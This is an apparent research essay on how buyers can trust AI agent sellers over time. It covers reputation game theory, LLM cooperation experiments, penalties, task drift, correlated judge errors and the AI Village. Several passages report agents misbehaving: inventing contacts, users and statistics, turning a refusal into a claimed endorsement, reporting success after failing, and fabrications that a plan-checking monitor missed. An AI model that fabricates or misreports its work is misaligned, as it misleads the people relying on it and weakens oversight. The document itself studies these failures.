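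The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has begun to discuss part of the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two working groups at its recent San Francisco meeting discussed the difference between the identity of a piece of software and the identity of one running instance. Two copies of an agent have the same software identity but different instance identities. A buyer that sees only the software identity cannot tell which copy damaged its file, and one that sees only the instance identity may treat the agent as a stranger after every restart. The buyer needs both, together with the model version and the dates of the last memory reset and change of owner.

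Flanagan warns that such details can expose the people behind agents, because services could use a stable identifier to link one person's activities across many settings. A company that sells data cleaning can reasonably publish its ownership history, but someone whose personal agent is helping them find a job or manage an illness has good reason to keep that history private.

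## Does a good reputation keep giving an agent reason to behave well?

A seller may start doing worse work if careful work stops being profitable, even if its model, instructions and owner stay the same for years. A good reputation helps keep careful work profitable by bringing in future orders, which the seller would lose by cheating. How long this incentive lasts depends on what buyers can see and on whether they still have anything to learn about the seller.

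### When future orders outweigh cheating

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a small game that fits the mail-order company well. Each month, the seller chooses between careful and careless work. At the same time, the buyer chooses whether to send its full customer file or only a part whose loss would do little harm. In each cell of the table, the first number is the seller's gain and the second is the buyer's.

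| | Buyer sends the full file | Buyer sends part of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Careless work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller earns 1 more by being careless, whatever the buyer does. If the buyer and seller deal only once, the seller would therefore be careless, and a buyer that expected this would send only part of the file. Each would gain 1, although both would gain more from careful work on a full file. The buyer benefits from sending the full file only if it thinks the seller is more likely to be careful than careless.

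Repeated dealings can solve this problem if the buyer sees exactly how the seller worked. Suppose the buyer sends full files until the first careless month and partial files ever after. A careful seller then gains 2 a month, while a cheat gains 3 once and 1 a month from then on. The better choice depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value now of a gain of 1 next month. Expressed as monthly averages, careful work pays if

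2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ,

so δ must be at least 1/2. More generally, if cheating brings a one-time gain of *G* and costs the seller *v* in every later month, the seller has reason to stay honest as long as

*G* ≤ *v*δ/(1 − δ).

If interest is 1% a month and the dealings have a 2% chance of ending each month, δ is about 0.97 and the right-hand side is about 33*v*. The seller would not risk its future orders to save a few hours' work, but it would steal a customer file worth 50 months of profit from those orders.

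Neither condition includes the length of the seller's past record. A seller in its tenth year has as much reason to be careful as one in its first if both expect their dealings to continue for the same length of time.

### What a known end date does

Suppose both sides know that the contract ends after 60 months. In month 60 the seller has no future orders to lose, so it will be careless, and the buyer will send only part of the file. Since month 60 will go badly whatever happens in month 59, the seller has no reason to be careful in month 59 either. The same argument applies to month 58, and so on back to the first month. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) note in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that this reasoning allows only careless work on partial files in every month, however long the contract is.

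People rarely reason back that far, but they do behave differently near the end. In laboratory games with a known last round, 10–20% of people typically still cooperate in that round (Affonso, 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

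An eBay seller usually knows when it will leave, but its buyers do not, so they cannot become more cautious in time. An owner that plans to retire an agent in June has the same advantage. If neither side knows the date, the chance of an ending only lowers δ, which weakens the incentive to behave well much less.

### How a chance of commitment helps a patient seller

So far, the buyer has known that the seller is *strategic*, meaning that it does whatever pays best. Suppose instead that the buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the seller is *committed* and will always be careful, even at a loss. In 1989 and 1992, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved that this small chance can be very valuable to a patient strategic seller, because the seller can imitate a committed one.

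When buyers see exactly how the seller worked, a seller that imitates a committed one by always working carefully receives a partial file at most six times. A buyer sends a partial file only if it thinks careful work is at most 50% likely. If the seller is careful anyway, the probability that buyers assign to its being committed at least doubles. That probability starts at 1%, so after six such months it exceeds 50% and buyers stop sending partial files. Even if these are the first six months, the seller averages at least 2δ⁶ a month, which is 1.67 for δ = 0.97 and 1.88 for δ = 0.99. Without the chance of commitment, it might have gained only 1 a month.

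Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 result covers buyers that see only noisy outcomes. Suppose a file turns out well 90% of the time after careful work and 60% of the time after careless work. If buyers know the seller is strategic, its average payoff is at most 1.67 by Cripps and colleagues' formula, because buyers must sometimes punish a careful seller for bad luck. If buyers think the seller might be committed to careful work, a sufficiently patient seller can expect an average close to 2.

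The possibility that a seller is committed also weakens the effect of an end date. A strategic seller with a 60-month contract may be careful for most of it so that buyers keep thinking it might be committed.

### Why a strategic seller's reputation runs out

Cripps and colleagues showed that this benefit is temporary under certain conditions. In their model, one seller deals with a succession of buyers. Each buyer cares only about its own purchase and can see all past outcomes.

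The outcomes must be noisy. Careful work can produce a bad file and careless work can produce a good one, so no single file proves anything, although a long enough series would reveal how a seller usually works. The seller must also have a fixed type, either committed or strategic, that buyers cannot observe.

The last condition is that the committed behaviour is not an equilibrium of a single dealing, because a reputation for something the seller would do anyway could last forever. Careful work meets this condition, since a strategic seller that receives a full file gains 1 by being careless.

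Under these conditions, if the seller is strategic, buyers' belief that it is committed falls to zero with probability one in every Nash equilibrium. This does not happen if the seller really is committed.

The proof assumes that the seller is strategic but buyers never find this out. Buyers see an endless series of outcomes, so they can remain unsure only if a strategic seller's outcomes look like a committed seller's. They must therefore expect careful work from both types, and they send full files whatever the latest outcome was. The seller eventually realises this. A careless month would then gain it 1 and lose it almost nothing, so it stops being careful. But then its outcomes no longer look like a committed seller's, so buyers would find out its type, which contradicts the assumption.

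Bayes' rule shows why careless months become so cheap. If committed sellers spoil 10% of files and others spoil 40%, a buyer that believes with probability *b* that a seller is committed should lower this belief after a bad file to

0.1*b*/(0.1*b* + 0.4(1 − *b*)).

A belief of 0.90 falls to 0.69, but a belief of 0.999 falls only to 0.996. If the seller becomes permanently careless and buyers keep using these figures, their belief takes an average of about nine files to fall below one half from 0.90, and about 24 from 0.999. A long good record thus makes it easier to get away with poor work, although the small amount of evidence from each lapse still adds up.

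This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which is about the average gain a seller can expect at the outset and requires enough patience for a given starting belief. Cripps and colleagues hold the seller's patience fixed and follow the belief until it is too low for imitation to be worthwhile. Mailath and Samuelson describe an example in which both results hold. The seller expects to average more than 1.75 a month, yet if it is strategic, it will almost certainly end up doing careless work on partial files every month. The early buyers get the careful work, so a buyer has good reason to care how early it buys.

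The mail-order company is a single buyer that stays for years and need not tell the seller what it thinks. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the theorem to this case and proves that reputations also disappear in games with a fixed end, if the games are long enough. Neither theorem gives how many months this takes in a particular market, so reputation may still work well in a five-year-old market.

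### What keeps the incentive alive

A reputation can last forever if buyers see exactly how the seller worked, because the first careless month exposes the seller. To escape the theorem, buyers would have to observe the work itself. Checking every returned file perfectly would not be enough, because even a careful AI agent spoils some files, and buyers would still have to guess whether the seller had been careless or unlucky.

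Reputations can also last if sellers are sometimes replaced without buyers noticing. In a model that Mailath and Samuelson published in 2001, a seller is either competent or inept, and each month there is a small chance that a new one takes over. Buyers can therefore never be sure that they are still dealing with a competent seller. If careful work is cheap enough, a competent seller can have reason to be careful every month, to show that an inept one has not replaced it.

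The table shows the effect, assuming half of all replacements are competent, competent sellers spoil 10% of files and inept ones spoil 40%. The last column gives buyers' belief that a seller is competent after one bad file, when that belief had been as high as possible.

| Chance of replacement each month | Highest possible belief that the seller is competent | Belief after one bad file |
|---|---|---|
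| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 97% | 88% |
| 10% | 87% | 61% |

Replacement preserves a seller's incentive to behave well because it makes old evidence less useful. At a 10% replacement rate, one bad file lowers a top seller's reputation by 26 percentage points, but buyers still have a 13% doubt about a seller with a perfect record. At 0.1%, buyers can be almost certain about a seller with a long record, so one lapse does very little damage to its reputation. Frequent replacement also shortens the time a seller can expect to benefit from its reputation, so a higher rate does not always lead to more careful work.

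Mailath and Samuelson showed only that an equilibrium with lasting careful work exists. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, proved a lower limit on a strategic seller's expected payoff in any equilibrium, after any past record. This limit is close to the full value of commitment if replacements are rare and the seller is patient enough, for instance because it deals very often. Suppose 2% of sellers change each month, 1% of newcomers are committed, and δ is 0.97 a month. In the game above, with 90% and 60% good files, their formula guarantees the seller nothing if it cleans one file a month, but an average of about 1.65 per file if it cleans one a day. As with learning from past results, the frequency of dealings matters more than the number of years.

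A third way to preserve reputations is to limit what buyers can see. Mailath and Samuelson give a simple case, based on work by Qingmin Liu, in which buyers see only what the seller did in the previous month. A strategic seller is always careless after a careful month and is careful half the time after a careless one. It can keep rebuilding its reputation forever, even though it is careless in two-thirds of all months. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) found similar cycles when buyers can see longer records, with the seller building up an unbroken record of good work and then immediately exploiting it.

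Ekmekci (2011) found a better arrangement, in which a rating agency sees all the outcomes but publishes only the seller's current rating, chosen from a short list. Buyers cannot work out the seller's type from the rating, and the threat of a low rating keeps the seller careful except during rare periods of punishment. So a marketplace might get better work by publishing a coarse grade instead of a complete history. However, Ekmekci proved only that this can happen in equilibrium, and a buyer worried about rare leaks would still want the full record.

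Many software buyers would count outcomes rather than reason about sellers' types. Jehiel and Samuelson (2012) studied buyers that assume each kind of seller does good work at a fixed frequency. A patient strategic seller first makes sure its record is good enough, then mixes careful and careless work so that buyers remain only just willing to trust it. If the mail-order company's agent drops any seller whose score falls below 0.8, a seller that could be right 95% of the time has reason to be right little more than 80% of the time.

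The buyer can also respond to a strategic seller by leaving. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies voters who can replace a politician after seeing noisy results, but the model also fits buyers and sellers. Some politicians always work hard, and others do so only if it pays. When incentives are too weak to keep the second kind working in every period, voters in every equilibrium eventually settle on a politician of the first kind and keep that politician forever. When incentives are strong enough, everyone always works hard in at least one equilibrium, but in others some politicians shirk even in the long run.

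In this model, age can help a system even though reputation doesn't make its strategic members behave well, because those members eventually lose their places. But good politicians in the model never turn bad, whereas a seller can if its owner switches its underlying model.

### Do AI agents fit the model?

These models assume a seller that works out which choice earns the most. An AI agent's dispositions come from training, so it may be careful or cheat even when the other choice would earn more.

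In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and told the models the probability that a game would end after each round. With their payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can support cooperation only if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing. That chance was 90% or 75% in most tournaments and 25% in one. Google's Gemini turned to defection as the expected number of remaining rounds fell, as a strategic player would. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and did very badly among hostile opponents.

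Affonso compared 25 newer models in games with a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 began at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time at the end. Gemini 3 Pro's behavior is close to that of the theory's strategic seller, while Claude Opus 4.6's is closer to that of the committed one. Affonso cautions that the Claude models may just not have reasoned backward from the last round.

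Smaller models often seem unable to apply the reasoning that a good reputation is no longer useful in the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters kept contributing to a common pot in an announced final round at all but one randomness setting. By contrast, an agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) became slightly more selfish in round 9 and chose the most profitable selfish move in the last round.

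Hiding when the game ends may therefore help with models that reason about the end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know the game would stop after 15 rounds cooperated 89–95% of the time throughout. The experiment had no matching game with a known end, so we can't tell how much of this cooperation was due to the secrecy.

Even if a buyer had identified a cooperative seller, it could not rely on that disposition lasting for years. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. A new model version can thus turn a committed seller into a strategic one, or the reverse, while the seller keeps the same name. This closely resembles the hidden replacement that sustains reputations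 in theory, except that the owner chooses when it happens.

An agent's owner may act strategically even if the model does not. An honest model will not invent postcodes to save effort, but its owner can switch to a cheaper model once a long good record has made buyers slow to react to a drop in quality. The theory of strategic sellers then applies to the owner's choice of model, so evidence about how the model plays games is not enough to decide how far to trust the service.

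### What deposits and penalties add

A deposit gives the seller something to lose that does not depend on its reputation or future orders. Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o controlled the buyers and sellers. Each seller chose the true quality of its goods and the quality it advertised. When sellers could lose only their reputations, they misrepresented quality and planned to cheat as the end of the simulation approached.

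In the other version of the market, sellers could attach a *warrant*, a deposit that they lost if the claim was false. The seller's profit on each item was

*P* − *C* − *xE*,

where *P* is the price for the advertised quality, *C* is the cost of the true quality and *E* is the deposit. The value of *x* is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the claim and 0 otherwise. A buyer that wins a challenge receives the deposit minus a fixed fee, so it has a reason to complain even if it will never deal with the seller again. Warrants reduced deception and made the market work better, including when messages put sellers under financial pressure.

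In the earlier example, carelessness saves the seller 1 and raises the chance of a bad file from 10% to 40%. If the seller pays a penalty *F* for every bad file, carelessness adds 0.3*F* to its expected penalties. The seller therefore has no financial reason to be careless when 0.3*F* ≥ 1, which requires *F* to be at least 3.33. This is true in the seller's first month, in its last month and after ten perfect years, as long as someone holds the deposit until the buyer has had time to find the faults.

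A careful seller would still pay an average of 0.33 a month in penalties for files it spoiled through bad luck. Noise reduced the seller's best possible average by the same amount, from 2 to 1.67, when buyers knew the seller was strategic. But buyers destroy value when they punish a seller by withholding full files, whereas a penalty goes to the buyer, so the seller can recover the penalty by charging a higher price.

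A deposit must be much larger than the gain from cheating if the cheating is hard to prove. If stealing a customer file is worth 50 and the buyer has a 25% chance of proving the theft, the deposit must exceed 200. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, buyers always learned the true quality after a purchase, but a buyer that cannot recognise an invented postcode will not challenge it, so a deposit of any size will have no effect.

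Other enforceable agreements may also work. *CoopEval* (2026) compared repeated dealings, reputation and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation between AI agents. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get all the agents to cooperate, especially when it was a contract. Giving agents more detailed information about a partner's past slightly reduced cooperation.

AI agents may not respond to a penalty merely because they know about it. Yu (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied AI merchants that could invent product features on a platform that could not check the facts. The platform reduced the reputation and sales of merchants that made unsupported claims. Stating this rule in a merchant's instructions did not produce the intended change in behaviour, but the merchant removed its unsupported claims after a separate step made it reflect on the sales it had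 lost. Knowing the rule would have been enough to change the behaviour of a strategic seller in the economic models. A marketplace for AI agents should therefore test whether its penalties change the agents' behaviour, and test again when the agents' models change.

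## Does trust earned under old conditions carry over when tasks and surroundings change?

A seller can keep the same model, owner and incentives for years and still become a poor choice if its buyer starts to need different work. Trust is always specific to a task and its conditions, and a seller's record is weak evidence about conditions it does not cover.

In *Decision making in open agent systems*, Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023) treat a system as open when agents or tasks come and go, or when agents' abilities change. One of their examples is a large business whose workers have to do different jobs as its goals shift with the market. Their research project, OASYS, also counts gradual shifts in what a task requires as openness. Most of this work is about how agents should plan, not whom they should trust, and according to *PLATO* (2026), researchers have paid most attention to changes in membership.

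### When the mix of jobs changes

Suppose the mail-order company sends its seller two kinds of file. Routine files contain European addresses, and the seller cleans 98% of them well. Hard files contain Japanese addresses, and it cleans only 60% of them well. If 5% of the files are hard, its overall success rate is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.96.

The company then expands in Japan, and half of its files are hard. The seller is exactly as good at each kind as before, unlike the simulated providers that switched from good to bad, but its overall rate falls to

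0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.79.

A buyer that stores only an overall score can't predict this, however long its record. After 1,000 files, the standard deviation of its estimate is about 0.6 percentage points, so it would be almost certain of a figure that is 17 points too high.

When the fall comes, the buyer is also likely to conclude wrongly that the seller has got worse. A CUSUM detector tuned to a drop from 96% to 79%, with one false alarm per 10,000 files, would raise an alarm after about 47 files. The buyer might then discard the seller's record, even though the 98% is still an excellent guide to routine files. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem in training, where the arrival of new tasks may lead a learning method to penalise agents that had nothing to do with them.

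A new mix of files can also change which seller is better. A rival that cleans 95% of routine files and 80% of hard ones cleans 94% overall when 5% of the files are hard, slightly less than the first seller. When half the files are hard, the rival cleans 88%, much more than the first seller. The two are equally good when about 13% of the files are hard.

The success of real AI agents varies greatly with the job. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found in 23,392 attempts at tasks that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became more complex. Tests made up of short tasks do not reveal this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, which averaged 81% on multiple-choice questions about labour law but 71% on administrative law. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models had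 to write their own answers, none averaged more than about 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The two scales differ, so the gap does not measure the loss exactly. The models' ranking was almost the same on both, so a buyer could have used the multiple-choice test to choose a model, but not to judge how far to rely on its written answers.

### Separate records for separate jobs

A buyer that notes the type of each job can forecast the effect of a new mix. It estimates a success rate *m*ₖ for each type *k* and weights it by *w*ₖ, the share of future jobs that will be of that type:

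*m* = Σ *w*ₖ*m*ₖ.

If σₖ is the standard deviation of each estimate, the standard deviation of the forecast is √(Σ *w*ₖ²σₖ²).

Suppose 950 of the buyer's 1,000 old files were routine and 50 were hard, and that 931 of the routine files and 30 of the hard ones went well. The Beta estimates are 0.98 and 0.60, so the buyer can forecast a success rate of 0.79 for an even mix before the first new file arrives. The forecast's standard deviation is 3.4 percentage points instead of 0.6, almost entirely because the buyer has seen only 50 hard files.

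With monthly files, the buyer has much less evidence. In five years it would see about three hard files, and if two of them went well, its estimate for hard files would be 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If it used finer categories, such as five countries, three file sizes and two deadlines, it would have 30 types and an average of only two files in each. Splitting a record evenly into *K* types multiplies the typical error for each type by √*K*. A long life helps because an older buyer has more files of each type and is more likely to have met unusual ones, as long as the same types of job keep coming back.

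Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, estimated how much separate records help, using public results for 14 AI agents on 168 tasks in seven apps. The best single agent completed 48.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the agents were chosen and scored on the same results. With an average of 24 tasks per app, an agent's success rate in a single app has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

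To make up for thin records, Xia and Wang let an agent's results in related skills count at a reduced weight β. If *s*₁ of *n*₁ jobs in the required skill went well, and *s*₂ of *n*₂ jobs in a related one, the estimate is

(*s*₁ + β*s*₂)/(*n*₁ + β*n*₂).

In simulations where agents differed widely and had done only one job per skill, this reduced the average shortfall relative to the best possible choice from 0.176 to 0.107. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight made the choices slightly worse.

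Borrowing can also mislead a buyer when one type of job dominates the record. The monthly buyer, for example, has two good hard files out of three and 56 good routine files out of 57. At Xia and Wang's value of β = 0.1, its estimate for hard files is 7.6/8.7, or 0.87. The three hard files alone give 0.67, which is much closer to the true 0.60. Borrowing is therefore better for ranking sellers than for deciding whether any of them is good enough. A dishonest seller could also exploit it by building a record on easy jobs, so Xia and Wang advise against borrowing for an agent with no direct record in the skill.

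Reports from witnesses need the same labels. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests replacing an agent's single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific skill or domain. A buyer with Japanese addresses could then search for sellers that other agents have vouched for on that kind of work.

When nobody has seen the new conditions before, the buyer has no old evidence to reweight and should instead widen its estimated range for the seller's success rate. If a fifth of next month's files come from a new country and the seller is right on 96% of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 77%, if it gets all the new country's files wrong, to 97%, if it gets them all right.

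The buyer can narrow this range if the new task resembles an old one. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a household robot and a simulated self-driving car succeed or fail at some tasks, then rated their trust in each machine for other tasks on a seven-point scale. For the household robot, their trust in a new task differed from their trust in the observed task by an average of 0.28 points if the two were in the same category and 1.78 points if they were not. Soh and colleagues fitted models to such ratings, including a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions become less certain the further a task is from those already observed.

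Software could sensibly copy that pattern, but the experiment measured what people believed, not whether they were right. Reid and colleagues note that even small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a language model's performance, so similarity may be a poor guide to how AI agents will perform.

### When the rules change

Sometimes the job stays the same but the standard for doing it well changes. Suppose the company has always wanted its seller to delete duplicate entries, and a new policy requires the seller to keep a copy of each for 30 days. A seller that goes on deleting them promptly now breaks the rule, and its four years of good scores are evidence that it will keep doing so. The buyer can't tell from the scores alone which old results would pass today, but it can score the returned files again under the new policy if it kept them.

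The seller must also replace the old rule in its own memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that permissions and policies can keep governing an agent's actions after they lapse. It recommends marking them as superseded, with dates and a note of who had the authority to change them. Many plain-text memories cannot do this. Even a correct memory may not be enough, because the survey cites research in which agents usually violated a user's correction even after recalling it.

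Experience can make an agent worse at coping with change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools and then changed the tools without telling them. Agents new to the task mostly succeeded, while experienced ones failed on most tasks. The experienced agents copied their earlier commands, even when the tool's description showed the change, and then reported success. The problem grew with experience, and announcing the update barely helped. This is strong evidence that long experience can hurt, which matters because buyers most trust the sellers with the longest records. But when a tool had not changed and its instructions were incomplete, agents succeeded because of their experience. After a known change, the company could therefore send a few test files to both its usual seller and a newcomer.

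Simulated cars in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) adapted better than the agents that Xu and colleagues tested, probably in part because the cars kept adjusting to the results of their actions, while Xu's agents repeated what had worked before. The cars took about 25,000 time steps to learn that east–west traffic should stop at a junction when paths conflict. When the traffic pattern reversed, they needed only about 6,000 steps to learn that east–west traffic should go. Even so, a car that had reliably stopped before the reversal did the wrong thing for much of those 6,000 steps.

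Conventions can change without any decision or announcement. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of language models settled on a shared name for something, and a minority that always used another name could convert the whole group once that minority reached a critical size. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a single run with one model in which a group of 24 agents abandoned its convention within 162 interactions after six committed agents challenged it. Some other models switched only when the minority was larger, and two never gave up their convention.

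In a market with 2% monthly turnover, newcomers could form such a minority in just over a year. If they all insist on a different date format, a seller that has faithfully used the old one for years could become incompatible with most of its customers.

### When many agents fail together

Some changes affect many agents at once, so switching sellers doesn't help. Only one of the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested could answer a question about a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, probably because the ruling was too recent for the others' training data. Other witnesses would also be little help if they relied on similar models with the same gap.

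*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, so the problem may grow as models improve. The results for Colombian law, from newer models, are consistent with this. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone.

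Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a group is worth. If *k* checkers have an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For nine models from seven families, the correlation φ was 0.39 on the main test, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Five of the nine models provided almost as many, 1.96, and at this correlation adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

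The table applies this to five checkers that each misjudge one file in ten. For the middle row, it assumes that all five act as one checker 39% of the time and independently otherwise.

| Five checkers | Effective votes | Majority is wrong | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 2 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Always fail together | 1 | 10% | 10% |

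Correlation between checkers most reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts, which a buyer would naturally trust most. A unanimous mistake happens once in 100,000 files if the checkers are independent, but about once in 26 if their correlation is 0.39.

Mixing model families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. By Kohli's formula, five checkers from one family count as 1.6 independent votes, and five from different families count as 2.1. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models gave only about two votes by the same measure. In their small panels, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

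Different models can still fail together if they consult the same faulty database or see one another's answers. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to move towards an apparent consensus even when it is wrong, and recommend hiding the other agents' answers until each has given its own.

Comparing sellers can help a buyer explain a decline. If one seller gets worse, the seller has probably changed, but if ten get worse in the same month, the likelier cause is the jobs, the rules or a model they share. A marketplace that pools buyers' results can detect such declines far sooner than a single buyer that buys monthly, which would need almost four years to detect the fall from 96% to 79%. But pooling only helps if the buyers recognise bad files. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it marks their wrong answers as correct when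 it would have given the same ones. If the buyers' checkers miss the same errors as the sellers, the scores may hardly fall when the files get worse.

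## What have long-running groups of AI agents shown?

Most experiments with AI agents stop after a few dozen rounds, before an agent has rewritten its memory many times or changed much through experience. Few groups have run for weeks or months on the open internet. Researchers observed two that did, the AI Village and OpenLife, but had no comparison group, so the events they recorded show what can happen but not how often or why. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but they compress months into a few steps. One simulation projects how agents might decline over time, but its figures are not measurements.

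### How memories lose their doubts

The AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer and internet access, and shares a group chat with the others. The staff set a new goal most weeks, such as organising an event or selling merchandise, then send one to four more messages during the week. Any viewer could write to the agents until August 2025, so humans had more influence at first.

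In the Village, an agent's memory is a text it writes for itself. After every 40 actions, the system encourages the agent to note down whatever it wants to keep. The agent then begins a new session, where it sees its notes and the latest events but not its earlier work. When the notes grow too long, the agent condenses them.

Kozobarich found that these rewrites tend to keep conclusions and lose the reasoning and uncertainty behind them. For example, a note that the agent checked a document thoroughly may remain after every detail of the check has been lost. Within a session, agents often catch such errors by comparing what they remember with the log of their actions. After several rewrites, however, the note contains no sign that there is anything to look up.

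Suppose each rewrite keeps a conclusion 99% of the time and the doubt attached to it 90% of the time. After 20 rewrites, the conclusion has an 82% chance of surviving and the doubt has a 12% chance. If the losses are independent, the agent has a 72% chance of remembering the conclusion without the doubt. These rates are invented, but whenever doubts fade faster than conclusions, an agent becomes more certain without any new evidence. An agent that keeps its opinion of a seller as text could forget that the opinion rested on a dozen easy files. The Beta model avoids this problem because its counts record the number of past dealings.

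Keeping more records did not solve the problem. The agents wrote handover notes, guides for newcomers and histories of the project, but rarely reread them. They can also ask another AI to search the chat from any period to answer a question, but they first have to suspect that they are missing something.

Some agents made up missing information and then forgot they had done so. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's o3 habitually invented plausible data when it could not find real data. During one goal, it invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent came to believe the list was real, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. The staff removed o3 after months of similar incidents.

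### How a refusal became an endorsement

In the autumn of 2025, the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, traces what the agents did with the replies. Only Heifer International answered, writing separately to two of the agents and declining both times. Kozobarich describes a single reply that was probably automated, but the project's own account matches the logs more closely.

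Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal from the charity Heifer showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as social proof. The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, but it later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, with nothing to reconcile them.

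A charity that heard from all four agents might have thought it had four independent reports, when all four were repeating one agent's misreading. Reports from agents that talk to each other are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports, even if no agent means to deceive. A buyer should ask each agent it consults what that agent observed itself, and agents should record where each claim in their memory came from.

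The Claude agents also made false claims when no colleague's false claim had prompted them. In a second campaign, they promoted a puzzle game to journalists. Most began accurately, but after five to ten emails they gradually started making up users, testimonials and statistics. Across the two campaigns, the agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained false statements, but only a few dozen emails reached anyone because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful.

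The agents seldom showed an intention to deceive. The project later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did so. A monitor that checks only for plans to lie would therefore have missed most of the false claims in the emails.

Tekofsky calls these events existence proofs. The Village had only one copy of each model, each with its own history, so nobody can tell whether a fresh copy would have behaved the same way. The agents also improved quickly. By the end of 2025, newer models tended to be more truthful and stay on task longer, and GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of imagining resources. These exact errors may not recur, but better models will still have to condense long histories and rely on what others tell them.

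### When agreement replaces evidence

In March 2026, the Village staff tested how 12 agents would cope with possible traitors while building a computer game together. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) reports that every agent privately rolled a die each morning. Any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day and vote by majority to exclude a suspect until the next morning.

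In AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, dice rolls produced an average of two saboteurs a day, and on about one day in nine there would be none. An accusation without good evidence would be wrong five times out of six. On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 said it had found the word "EGG" hidden in the spacing of GPT-5's code. The other agents voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, which was never a saboteur.

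The evidence was almost worthless. DeepSeek had turned irregular spaces into a string of 14 letters, each either E or G. A random string of that kind would contain "EGG" about 90% of the time, so the method would have flagged nearly any script with uneven spacing. None of the voters seems to have asked how often an innocent agent would fail the test.

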